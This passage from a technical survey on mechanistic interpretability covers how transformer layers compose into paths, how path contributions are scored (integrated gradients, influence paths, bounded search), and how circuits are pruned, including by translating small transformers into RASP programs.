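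The algorithm by Elhage and colleagues avoids the problem of judging paths in isolation, because it adds each order to all the lower ones. But they reported results only for a two-layer model. We can't tell from either experiment how far one could shorten the expansion of a large language model.

### How much current models build on earlier layers

Large language models have MLPs, so their outputs don't split exactly into path terms. Recent studies instead test whether later layers depend on the outputs of earlier ones. If they mostly don't, the model behaves like a collection of short paths, however many layers it has.

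In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. These contributions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but little when it was in the second half, although skipping a late layer affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore seem to make important but mostly separate adjustments to the prediction.

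This suggests that paths through several late layers are weak. Paths through several early layers could still be strong, and Csordás and colleagues found particular pairs of layers in which the later one builds directly on the earlier one, as in an induction head.

They also tested whether models use more depth on harder problems. They found no shift towards later layers on questions with more reasoning steps or on more difficult maths problems, with 20 examples per level. They then used linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the much shallower 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. But small models that they trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps, so transformers don't always use a fixed depth.

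In a follow-up study, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tried to find the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. The answer depended on the measure. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on school maths problems, three measures gave layers 46, 57 and 59. The first measure finds where layers switch from mostly erasing what is in the stream to strengthening it. The other two use the logit lens to find when the prediction starts to resemble the final one.

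The share of layers before this point was fairly stable across model sizes, and training models to reason at length didn't increase it. Harder tasks didn't clearly increase it either, but the measures are unreliable. For one 1.5B model, the same logit-lens measure placed the point at layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled task and found somewhat different results. Models read short family stories and had to combine between 2 and 10 relationships, such as "son" and "sister". Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out in one forward pass. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long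 ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Models also generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chains were longer. The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained models on the task, especially when they didn't try to preserve general language ability. The earlier studies averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which may have hidden such differences.

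*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mixture. Early layers mostly predict common tokens, and later layers replace these predictions with tokens that fit the context. In answers with several tokens, the first token takes more layers to predict than the rest.

### Many small updates

The loss provides another kind of evidence. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for the loss, with separate terms for width, depth and training data, to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models. The depth term scaled as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves this part of the loss.

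They explain this by averaging: if many layers make similar estimates with different errors, adding the estimates cancels some of the errors. This would support cutting the expansion off early, since averaging doesn't require one layer to build on another. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers changed the stream by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. The few tokens that stopped changing early were mostly the first in a document, not simpler words that needed less processing. Neighbouring layers' updates also pointed in fairly unrelated directions, which fits averaging better than many small steps along a smooth path.

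A power law doesn't prove this explanation, because small steps along a smooth path can also produce one. Liu and colleagues rely partly on toy networks without attention to distinguish the two explanations. Small updates can also depend entirely on earlier layers, so their size alone doesn't show how long the important paths are.

Measures that compare the residual stream across layers need even more care. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) defines an effective depth that equals the number of layers if the streams after different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same. But each layer adds to the stream without replacing it, so neighbouring streams share most of their content. Even if all $L$ layers wrote equally large, unrelated updates, the measure would be only $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2.

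For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, Gahtan and colleagues found values between 1.15 and 2.30. Most of the gap between these values and the layer counts follows from how a residual stream adds up the layers' updates, so the values do not by themselves show that the models use only about two layers. The values were usually somewhat below the reference value, mainly because the updates of different layers are correlated.

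### What layers compute only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, provide the strongest evidence against cutting the expansion off early. They isolate what a group of layers writes only when all of them are present. For two layers that add $g_1$ and $g_2$ to a stream $h$, this joint term is

$$U_{12} = g_2\big(h + g_1(h)\big) - g_2(h).$$

It is the part of the second layer's output that exists only because of the first. For a larger group $T$, they run every subset $S$ of its layers, skip the others, and combine the results $F^S$ with alternating signs:

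$$U_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S(h).$$

If the layers are linear, this gives exactly the term for the path through all of them. With two layers, for example, $(1+a)(1+b) - (1+a) - (1+b) + 1 = ab$. The definition also works for nonlinear layers, and the terms for all subsets still add up to the full output.

In the earlier MLP example, the stream is 3, attention adds −2, and a ReLU neuron takes the sum as input. The terms are 3 for the stream, −2 for attention alone, 3 for the MLP alone, and $\text{ReLU}(1) - \text{ReLU}(3) = -2$ for both, which add up to the correct output of 2. The order here counts layers instead of heads. Because the layers recalculate their attention patterns in every run, the joint terms also include query and key composition.

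Kim and Lim measured the joint terms of groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven models. They also deleted each joint term from the stream and compared the damage with the damage from deleting a random vector of the same size. Deleting the joint term of three layers cuts their expansion off at order two. The table gives the size of the joint term relative to what the last layer in the group writes, and the factor by which each deletion raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

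| Layers in the group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B: size before training | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-6.9B: size after training | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B: joint term deleted | 6.6× | 809× | 63× | 1,472× | 1,253× |
| Pythia-6.9B: random vector deleted | 3.0× | 2.0× | 5.4× | 162× | 898× |
| Amber-7B: size after training | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
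| Amber-7B: joint term deleted | 2.3× | 1.8× | 1.1× | 2.7× | 1.8× |
| Amber-7B: random vector deleted | 1.20× | 1.05× | 1.04× | 1.09× | 1.20× |

Before training, the joint terms shrink quickly as the group grows, so an early cutoff would lose little. After training, they no longer shrink quickly. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, deleting the joint term did more damage than deleting the random vector. The difference is sometimes very large, as for three layers of Pythia-6.9B, but it is small throughout Amber-7B.

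The large terms for long groups are harder to interpret. A relative size of 1.40 means that the joint term is larger than the last layer's entire actual output, so terms from smaller groups must partly cancel it. The calculation also skips layers that the model always uses, which produces streams the model never encountered in training. Some of the growth may therefore come from trained layers responding badly to unfamiliar inputs. Kim and Lim acknowledge that these streams are artificial and that they left interactions between distant layers largely unmeasured.

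Their results fit those of Csordás and colleagues better than it first appears. In Pythia-410M, the strongest joint terms were just after the first layers. Removing layers 3 to 6 from Pythia-6.9B raised its perplexity from 19.3 to 8,146, while removing layers 26 to 29 raised it only to 38.8. A single cutoff for the whole model may therefore be a poor choice. One could probably drop many of the paths that pass through several late layers, but would need to keep longer paths through the early layers.

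The right cutoff may also depend on the design of the residual stream. *DepthBench* (2026) compares how several designs use depth. In most of them, the deep layers become increasingly similar, but layers remain more distinct with attention residuals (the Kimi Team's weighted mixture of earlier outputs) and two versions of hyper-connections (which use several parallel streams). A cutoff that works for a model with an ordinary residual stream may therefore not work for these newer designs.

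## Measuring and ranking the contributions of single paths

We can score each path and keep those with the largest scores, instead of keeping all paths up to some order. The choice of score affects which paths we keep, because the usual scores measure different things.

### Four kinds of score

We can score a path from its weights alone, without any text. For a path through heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, one such score is the norm of its table, $\lVert W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E \rVert_F$. Elhage and colleagues' measure of V-composition is similar but leaves out the embedding and unembedding. Both measure only how strongly a path could act.

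A second score uses the frozen expansion of one run. It projects the vector that the path writes at the last position onto a token's row of $W_U$, which gives the path's contribution to that token's logit. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) does this for whole components, using the difference between two tokens' rows to measure each component's contribution to the difference between their logits. The contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities, because the softmax is nonlinear. *IG-Lens* (2026) instead scores layers, and its scores add up exactly to the change in a token's probability.

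A third score is the product of the derivatives along the path, usually multiplied by the input as well. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is the sum of the products of derivatives over all paths from that input. This score can differ from the frozen term. In the earlier example of a Swish neuron with inputs 3 and −2, the frozen terms were 2.19 and −1.46, which add up to the output of 0.73. The neuron's derivative at that point is 0.93, so the gradient scores are 2.78 and −1.86, which add up to about 0.93.

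Finally, we can ablate the path and measure the change in the output. This score depends on what else we ablate at the same time.

A small function shows how far these scores can disagree:

$$F(a, b) = 5 - \text{ReLU}(5 - a - b).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are positive, $F$ adds them but never exceeds 5. It has two paths, one from each input, through a single hidden unit. For $a = 6$ and $b = 2$, with 0 as the replacement value, the scores are:

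| Score | Path from a | Path from b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight product | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Frozen term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablating only this path | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablating everything except this path | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Gradient integrated from (0, 0) | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 |

The hidden unit is off at this input, so the frozen terms and the gradients are zero, and the frozen expansion assigns the whole output of 5 to the bias. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) uses the term "saturation" for this flattening of the output around the input. Ablating the path from $b$ does not change the output because $a$ alone reaches the limit, but $b$ by itself would give an output of 2. Only the scores in the last row add up to the change in the output from 0 to 5. In a linear network without biases, all of these scores except the weight product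 would agree.

### Integrating the gradient from a baseline

The last row uses integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the input is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. In the example, the sum of the inputs is $8\alpha$, which reaches 5 at $\alpha = 5/8$. The gradient for each input is 1 until that point and 0 afterwards, so the path from $a$ gets $6 \times 5/8 = 3.75$.

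In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Faragalla, Ganguli and Baccus divide this integral among the paths. If $A^l_{i_l}$ is the activation of neuron $i_l$ in layer $l$, where layer 0 is the input and layer $L$ the output, the contribution of a path is

$$C_{i_0, \dots, i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\, \frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

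The last factor is the total change in the path's input, $x_{i_0} - x'_{i_0}$. The other factors measure how strongly each neuron on the path responds to the one before it.

The proof that the contributions add up is short. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the output $y$ is the integral of $dy/d\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each $\alpha$, the chain rule splits $dy/d\alpha$ into a sum over all paths, with the product above as each path's term. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so

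$$\sum_p C_p = y(x) - y(x').$$

This property is called completeness. Its proof requires the gradient to exist along the line, except perhaps at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that networks with ReLU or max functions can violate this condition. For example, $\max(a, b)$ has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

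### From paths to neurons, edges and inputs

Liu, Faragalla and colleagues define the contribution of any part of a network as the sum of the contributions of the paths through it. Summing over all paths from one input recovers that input's integrated gradient. Summing over all paths through a hidden neuron gives neuron conductance, an older score, and we can score an edge the same way. If we divide a set of paths into groups that don't overlap, the groups' contributions add up to that of the whole set, so scores at different levels share one scale.

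Their toy model, $d = a + b - ab$, illustrates this. Each input has a direct path to the output and one through a unit $c$ that computes $ab$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero, the derivative of $c$ with respect to $a$ is $\alpha b$, so the path from $a$ through $c$ contributes

$$-\int_0^1 \alpha b \cdot a\, d\alpha = -\frac{ab}{2}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the paths from $a$ and $b$ through $c$ each contribute −1, and the direct paths contribute 1 and 2. Input $a$ therefore scores $1 - 1 = 0$, input $b$ scores $2 - 1 = 1$, and unit $c$ scores −2. The inputs' scores add up to the output, which is 1. Input $a$ scores 0 because its two paths cancel, which we can see only from the path scores.

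Ablating either path through $c$ removes the whole product, so each has an effect of −2 if the other is intact and 0 if it isn't. The contribution of −1 is the average of these two effects. Such an average over all combinations of the other paths is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is also complete, but with $k$ paths it requires testing $2^{k-1}$ combinations for each path. The two measures can differ. For the function $F$ above, the Shapley values are 4 and 1 instead of 3.75 and 1.25.

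One backward pass per integration step, with the gradients outside the chosen part set to zero, is enough to score a neuron or edge without listing its paths. Liu, Faragalla and colleagues used such sums on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. They chose two of its 12 blocks and grouped the paths by whether each path went through an attention head or bypassed the heads in each block.

For photos of pill bottles, the paths that bypassed the heads in both block 1 and block 10 carried nearly the whole output. For blocks 1 and 5, the largest part of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in block 1 but went through one in block 5. Paths through heads in both blocks had a small net contribution. Each group contains many paths, since a path could still take any route through the rest of the model.

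### Influence paths

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already defined the influence of a single path in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They required that the influences of all paths add up to the influence of the input, and used the chain rule to split it this way. Liu, Faragalla and colleagues acknowledge that their score for one path is mathematically equivalent. They added scores for whole subnetworks and a faster search.

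Lu, Mardziel and colleagues studied an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. They measured how whether a subject such as "boys" is singular or plural affects the model's preference for "run" over "runs". Their sentences had at most 41,561 paths between the model's gates, so they could calculate the contribution of every one.

The same route made the largest positive contribution in every type of sentence. When the verb directly followed a singular subject, this route accounted for 47% of the positive total. In the sentences with 41,561 paths, its share was 7% for singular subjects and 3% for plural ones.

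They then tested the route on sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb. The full model chose the right verb 87% of the time. Fixing the activations on the subject's main route at their averages lowered accuracy to 51%, close to guessing. With only that route intact, accuracy was 70%. The route was necessary for this task, but it didn't account for all of the model's accuracy. Fixing the second noun's main route, rather than the subject's, raised accuracy to 93%, because that noun often pushed the model towards the wrong verb.

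### Choosing the baseline

A path's contribution depends on the baseline. For the function $F$, a baseline of (0, 2) instead of (0, 0) gives the path from $a$ a contribution of 3 and the path from $b$ a contribution of 0. Since $b$ is 2 at both ends of the line, it can't contribute to any change in the output. For the same reason, a black baseline gives dark pixels almost no credit, even if they belong to the object in a picture. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this problem.

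*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests using a black image as the baseline for image models and an all-zero embedding for text models, and notes that one can usually find a baseline with an output near zero. A narrower question may need a more specific baseline. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues used the midpoint between the embeddings of a noun's singular and plural forms, so that only grammatical number changed along the line from baseline to input.

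Liu, Faragalla and colleagues compared black, gray, white and average images as baselines for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They examined the 16,384 paths from one neuron to the logit for "3". The strongest paths under the black baseline generally overlapped by more than 80% with the strongest under the others. On most images, nearly all of the top 1,000 paths also kept their signs when the baseline changed. On a few, nearly all of them flipped, because the neuron's activation on the image lay between its values at the two baselines, so it rose from one baseline to the image and fell from the other.

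These results are reassuring for this network, but they cover a single neuron in a simple image classifier. They don't show that rankings in a language model would be equally stable.

The number of integration steps matters too, because a computer can only approximate the integral. In the vision transformer, the contributions for the pill bottle class differed from the true output change by 1.8% with 128 steps and by 0.2% with 512 steps.

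### The strongest gradient path

The strongest path is easiest to find with the gradient at the input, without integration. Backpropagation works backward from the output and sums over all paths without listing them. At each node, it multiplies the derivative of each outgoing edge by the gradient at the node that edge leads to, then adds the products.

*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the addition in backpropagation with a maximum, so each node keeps only the largest product of derivatives along any path from it to the output. This works because, at least for positive numbers, multiplication distributes over the maximum as it does over addition, as in $2 \times \max(3, 5) = \max(6, 10)$. A negative derivative turns the largest product into the smallest, so each node stores both its most positive and its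 most negative product. The running time is still proportional to the number of edges.

To see what this search can miss, take the network

$$y = \text{ReLU}(3 - 6a + 5b - 2c) + \text{ReLU}(4a + 2b + c - 7)$$

with all three inputs equal to 2. We call the two hidden units $p$ and $q$. At this input, $p$ is off and $q$ is on, so the strongest gradient path goes from $a$ through $q$, with a product of 4.

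If we integrate from a baseline of zero, $p$ is on for the first half of the line and $q$ for the second half. Every input changes by 2, and each unit is on half the time, so the contributions equal the weights:

| | Through p | Through q |
|---|---|---|
| From a | −6 | 4 |
| From b | 5 | 2 |
| From c | −2 | 1 |

They add up to 4, which matches the output's rise from 3 to 7. The strongest path now goes from $a$ through $p$, and the gradient at the input does not capture this path at all.

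Du and colleagues applied their method to a six-layer version of BERT, a language model that fills in masked words. In each of 670 sentences, they traced the strongest gradient path from the subject to the choice between two verb forms. This path mostly followed the skip connections until the last layer, where it always went through attention. In 76% of cases, it entered that layer's attention through the keys, which a frozen expansion leaves out.

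Their method finds only one path, and they left the search for several to future work. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues solved the same kind of problem that year in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023). They find the strongest path, group the remaining paths by where they first depart from it, and find the strongest in each group. The best of these is the second-strongest overall, and repeating this gives the third, and so on. The method is exact and takes polynomial time for paths through single neurons, but it is only approximate for paths through whole nodes, each with many neurons, because a path's score is then a sum of products.

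### Searching integrated contributions

Integration causes the same difficulty even for single neurons. With $N$ integration steps, a path's contribution is a sum of $N$ products, and the best way to continue a path may differ from step to step. Liu, Faragalla and colleagues therefore use a search based on upper bounds.

They build paths from the input towards the output. A prefix is the beginning of a path up to some neuron, and it represents every path that starts that way. Let $v_t$ be the product along the prefix at step $t$, including the change in the input and the weight of the step, and $s_t$ the product along the rest of the path. The path's contribution is then $\sum_t v_t s_t$. The search works as follows:

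1. Go backward through the network once. For every neuron and every step $t$, calculate $R(t)$, the largest absolute product along any route from that neuron to the output. This is the maximum from before, applied to absolute values.
2. Start a priority queue, a list sorted by size, with one entry that represents all paths.
3. Take the largest entry from the queue. If it is a prefix, extend it by each possible next neuron and add the results to the queue. An unfinished prefix gets the bound $\sum_t |v_t| R(t)$. A complete path gets the exact size of its contribution, $|\sum_t v_t|$.
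4. If the largest entry is a complete path, return it. Stop after $k$ paths.

No path that starts with a prefix can exceed the prefix's bound, because

$$\Big|\sum_t v_t s_t\Big| \le \sum_t |v_t|\,|s_t| \le \sum_t |v_t|\, R(t).$$

Every path that the search hasn't returned is represented in the queue by either its own entry or exactly one prefix. When the largest entry is a complete path, its value is the path's exact size, so no remaining path can be stronger. The search therefore returns paths in order from strongest to weakest.

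For example, in the network above, with one integration step in each half of the line, the best continuation from $a$ has size 6 in the first half (through $p$) and 4 in the second half (through $q$). The bound for $a$ is therefore $6 + 4 = 10$. No path reaches 10, since none can go through both $p$ and $q$. The bounds for $b$ and $c$ are $5 + 2 = 7$ and $2 + 1 = 3$.

| Entry taken | Result | Queue afterwards |
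|---|---|---|
| All paths | Add a, b and c | a ≤ 10, b ≤ 7, c ≤ 3 |
| a ≤ 10 | Add its two paths | b ≤ 7, a–p = 6, a–q = 4, c ≤ 3 |
| b ≤ 7 | Add its two paths | a–p = 6, b–p = 5, a–q = 4, c ≤ 3, b–q = 2 |
| a–p = 6 | Return the strongest path | b–p = 5, a–q = 4, c ≤ 3, b–q = 2 |
| b–p = 5 | Return the second | a–q = 4, c ≤ 3, b–q = 2 |
| a–q = 4 | Return the third | c ≤ 3, b–q = 2 |

After the second row, the search has found the strongest path but can't return it yet, because a path from $b$ could have a size of up to 7. The search finds the top three paths without calculating either path from $c$. In a large network, discarding one prefix can skip an enormous number of paths.

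### How far the search scales

The largest test used a network for handwritten digits with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons, which has $784 \times 128^{12}$ or about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ paths. The search found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop.

Liu, Faragalla and colleagues also tried a simpler beam search, which builds paths from the most important edges or neurons in each layer, but it was much less efficient. To include all the true top paths in a network with three hidden layers, it had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested when it used edges, and about 10,000 times as many when it used neurons.

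The search is not guaranteed to be fast. The bounds are exact for one integration step but can be far too high for many steps, and the search then has to extend many useless prefixes. In the tests, the running time grew roughly linearly with width but faster than linearly with depth. The 12-layer run also needed up to 80 GB of memory, more than twice what the laptop had. For GPT-2 Small, storing the derivatives between all pairs of neurons in two layers would take 2.5 TB.

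Paths through whole attention heads are far fewer but harder to bound, because each head contains many neurons whose effects can add up or cancel. So although the definition applies to transformers, no one has yet run the search on a language model.

Even a perfect ranking can leave too many paths to examine. In the network with three hidden layers, less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output change, compared with about 1% of the edges in a layer and nearly 10% of the neurons. But that network has 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them is still 1.6 million paths.

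### Influence patterns in BERT

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the first attempt to rank integrated paths in a transformer, in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*. They used an approximate search over at least $10^{11}$ paths per sentence, noting that methods like the maximum above work for simple gradients but not for integrated ones.

They therefore worked with patterns, which are lists of nodes. Each pattern represents all paths through its nodes, so a short list covers many paths. The search starts with only an input word and the output. At each layer, it adds the token position that gives the pattern the largest influence. It then chooses one attention head or the skip connection for each layer, which leaves a single path. In tests, the patterns found by this greedy search beat nearly all of 1,000 random patterns, but the search may miss the best one.

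The important paths took a skip connection instead of a head 75.4% of the time. In the six-layer model with eight heads per layer, random choices would do so only about 11% of the time. The important paths therefore went through roughly one or two heads, compared with about five for a typical path. On the grammar tasks, the selected single paths carried between 14% and 21% of the positive influence, although they made up fewer than two in a million paths. For sentiment analysis, which used a larger model, they carried only about 1%.

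Lu, Wang and colleagues also set everything outside the patterns to zero. When they kept the chosen positions intact, accuracy was 96% to 100% on all seven tasks, compared with 52% to 60% for random patterns of the same size. When they kept only the chosen heads and skip connections, accuracy was 56% to 89%. These results support the choice of positions much more strongly than the choice of single paths.

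Even the high accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. On one task, choosing between "himself" and "herself", the reduced model scored 99% and the full model only 73%. The test used only the word patterns that pushed the model towards the correct answer, so it removed much of what causes the full model's mistakes.

### Later methods for transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for one important MLP neuron per layer. To score a set of neurons, they raise the neurons together from zero to their actual values and integrate the gradients. They build the set layer by layer, adding the neuron that gives the highest score. The score measures the neurons' joint effect rather than how a signal passes from one to the next. It also isn't complete, because it multiplies each neuron's value by the gradients of all the chosen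 neurons. For the function $w_1 + 2w_2$ with both values equal to 1, the output is 3 but the score is $(1 + 1)(1 + 2) = 6$.

Other methods score edges and then assemble them into routes. Information flow routes, by Ferrando and Voita, estimate how much each component contributes to the residual stream it writes to. *The Same But Different* (2024) notes that, unlike path patching, this method doesn't need pairs of nearly identical prompts, but it tends to find larger circuits with more generic components. Attribution graphs like those in *Circuit Tracing* usually explain a logit, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses them to explain how strongly the residual stream points in the direction of a chosen concept.

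Adding up all the routes can also be misleading, because early tokens have more routes to the output regardless of their content. In a decoder-only model, a route through two heads can go from the fifth token back to the first in five ways, depending on where it stops in between, but back to the fifth token itself in only one. *RIFT* (2026) compared route scores with the effects of changing the input and found that this difference in the number of routes distorts scores that add them all up. A single strong route was a better sign that a token's content mattered.

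## Pruning a transformer to a small set of paths

Pruning methods remove parts of a model as long as its output stays nearly the same, without ranking paths or needing a full list of them. They usually start from a coarse graph of components and edges, score the edges, and remove the weakest. They then split what remains into finer pieces, such as paths, and prune again. If the first round leaves five heads, each in a different layer, an attention-only model has at most $2^5 = 32$ paths left, even if it had trillions before.

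### Nodes, edges and paths

What survives depends on what a method removes. In the worked two-layer example, the terms were 2 for the direct path, 3 for the first head, −1.5 for the second head and −3 for the path through both. With frozen attention patterns, removing different parts gives:

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The first head | 0.5 |
| The edge from the first head to the output | −2.5 |
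| The edge from the first head to the second | 3.5 |

A method that tests whole heads would discard the first head because its two terms cancel, while one that tests single edges would keep both of the head's outgoing edges because cutting either changes the output by 3.

Pruning edges allows a more precise selection of paths than pruning nodes. In a two-layer attention-only model, every path has an edge that no other path uses (for a path through two heads, the edge between them), so cutting edges can leave any chosen set of paths. With three or more layers this can fail, as in the earlier example of two paths that cross at one head. Removing whole paths can still leave any set, but it requires calculating each path's signal separately.

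Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its components, including edges that the search had removed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared this with keeping only the selected edges. Keeping the extra edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look successful because of connections that aren't part of it.

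### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works back from the output and tests each edge in turn. It replaces the signal on the edge with its value on a corrupted input that lacks the information needed for the task. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge and continues with the smaller graph. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC on a copying task in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it kept about 31% of the edges in the smallest model and about 3% in the largest.

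This search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a removal. If either of two edges is enough to produce the right answer, ACDC removes the one it tests first because that edge looks unnecessary, and the other then looks essential.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested how much the order matters. They ran ACDC on GPT-2 with the name-completion task described earlier, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to prefer the default order.

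Information flow routes, a method Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, starts at the prediction and works backwards, keeping the edges whose estimated contributions exceed a threshold. It takes much less compute than testing every edge separately, but the estimates come from a single run and don't measure what happens when an edge is removed.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues go furthest in pruning actual paths. They translate small transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and then shorten the program. Their dialect has four main operations:

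- **Select** calculates attention scores from one query variable and one key variable.
- **Aggregate** adds up the scores, applies softmax, and averages a variable over positions with the resulting weights.
- **Element-wise operations** do the work of the MLPs.
- **Project** turns a variable into a contribution to the logits.

Each variable corresponds to a path. For a path that starts at the tokens, the variable holds their one-hot vectors after the path's attention heads have averaged them. It has one entry per vocabulary item, which gives that token's share of the attention. The OV matrices go into the tables that the `select` and `project` operations use. In the logit expansion's $A \otimes W$, the variable holds the pattern part and the tables hold the weight part. This keeps both readable because neither depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream.

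The translation reproduces the model exactly if layer normalization is linear, an assumption discussed earlier. The table breaks down the program's length for two models with four heads per layer, calculated with Huang and colleagues' counting code. Here each MLP is split into a sum of smaller MLPs that each take one input.

| Type of line | 1 layer | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Select, one for each query-key pair | 16 | 16,161,616 |
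| Aggregate | 8 | 8,888 |
| Single-input MLP | 10 | 11,110 |
| Project | 20 | 20,000 |
| Bias and final prediction | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 56 | 16,201,616 |

The program starts with two variables, one for tokens and one for positions. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because a path can skip the attention layer or take one of four heads, and can then skip the MLP or go through it. After four layers, there are 20,000 variables. Each of the last layer's four heads needs a line for every ordered pair of the 2,000 variables entering that layer, so these heads alone account for 16 million lines.

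### Three rounds of pruning

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the long program by pruning in three stages:

1. They prune edges between components, treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The four-layer model has only 532 such edges. Cutting one removes every program line that depends on it.
2. They split the surviving value connections into paths and prune those. If the output reads head B, and B's value reads head A and an MLP, then the single edge from B to the output becomes two paths, one through A and B and one from the MLP through B. To separate their signals, they run B once for each value input with the same attention pattern.
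3. They multiply out the attention scores of the remaining heads and prune the query-key pairs.

The third stage also adds scores that depend only on the key, because a head may attend more to certain tokens whatever the current token is. Scores that depend only on the query aren't needed, because they don't change the attention weights.

In the first two stages, a trained gate decides whether each connection stays. During training, the gate mixes the real signal $s(x)$ with a constant vector $c$:

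$$\alpha\, s(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, c .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the connection is intact, and with $\alpha = 0$ it carries no information about the input. The constant is trained too, so that it does as little damage as possible. In the third stage, the replacement for a removed pair is simply zero. Training minimizes

$$\text{KL}(\text{original output} \,\|\, \text{pruned output}) + \lambda \sum_e \theta_e ,$$

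where the KL divergence measures how much the two output distributions differ and $\theta_e$ is the probability of keeping connection $e$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program but usually a worse match. All gates train at the same time, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which the method visits the edges, as it does with ACDC.

After pruning, Huang and colleagues try to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple ones from a library, such as a table that matches identical tokens. They count an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program agrees with the model at every position where the model was trained to predict. They choose the shortest program that passes.

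For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, both models in the table above shrank to three lines. The first line collects a histogram of the characters, the second turns it into logits, and the third applies softmax. Three of the four layers in the larger model therefore seem unnecessary for this task.

Other programs are longer but still readable. In the program for sorting a list of numbers, a head attends mostly to numbers slightly larger than the current one. An MLP then picks the number with the most attention, which comes next in the sorted list. For copying a string that has no repeated tokens, the method produced an induction head that no one had specified in advance.

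### Which models become short programs

The models were small GPT-2-style transformers with one to four layers, trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues tested them on inputs of up to 150 tokens because earlier theory predicted that models able to handle longer inputs would have short RASP programs.

This largely held for the selected models. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model worked on longer inputs, and the method converted every such model in the main comparison into a program. It did not convert the models that failed on longer inputs. The result was less clear for 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Fourteen models worked on longer strings, but the method succeeded on only nine of these, and on none of the other three.

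The five unexplained models relied on the nonlinear part of layer normalization. For example, the method failed for nested brackets with a maximum depth of 3, although it worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12. A rule for depth 3 is no harder to write than one for depth 4, so the failure probably comes from how that model learned the task.

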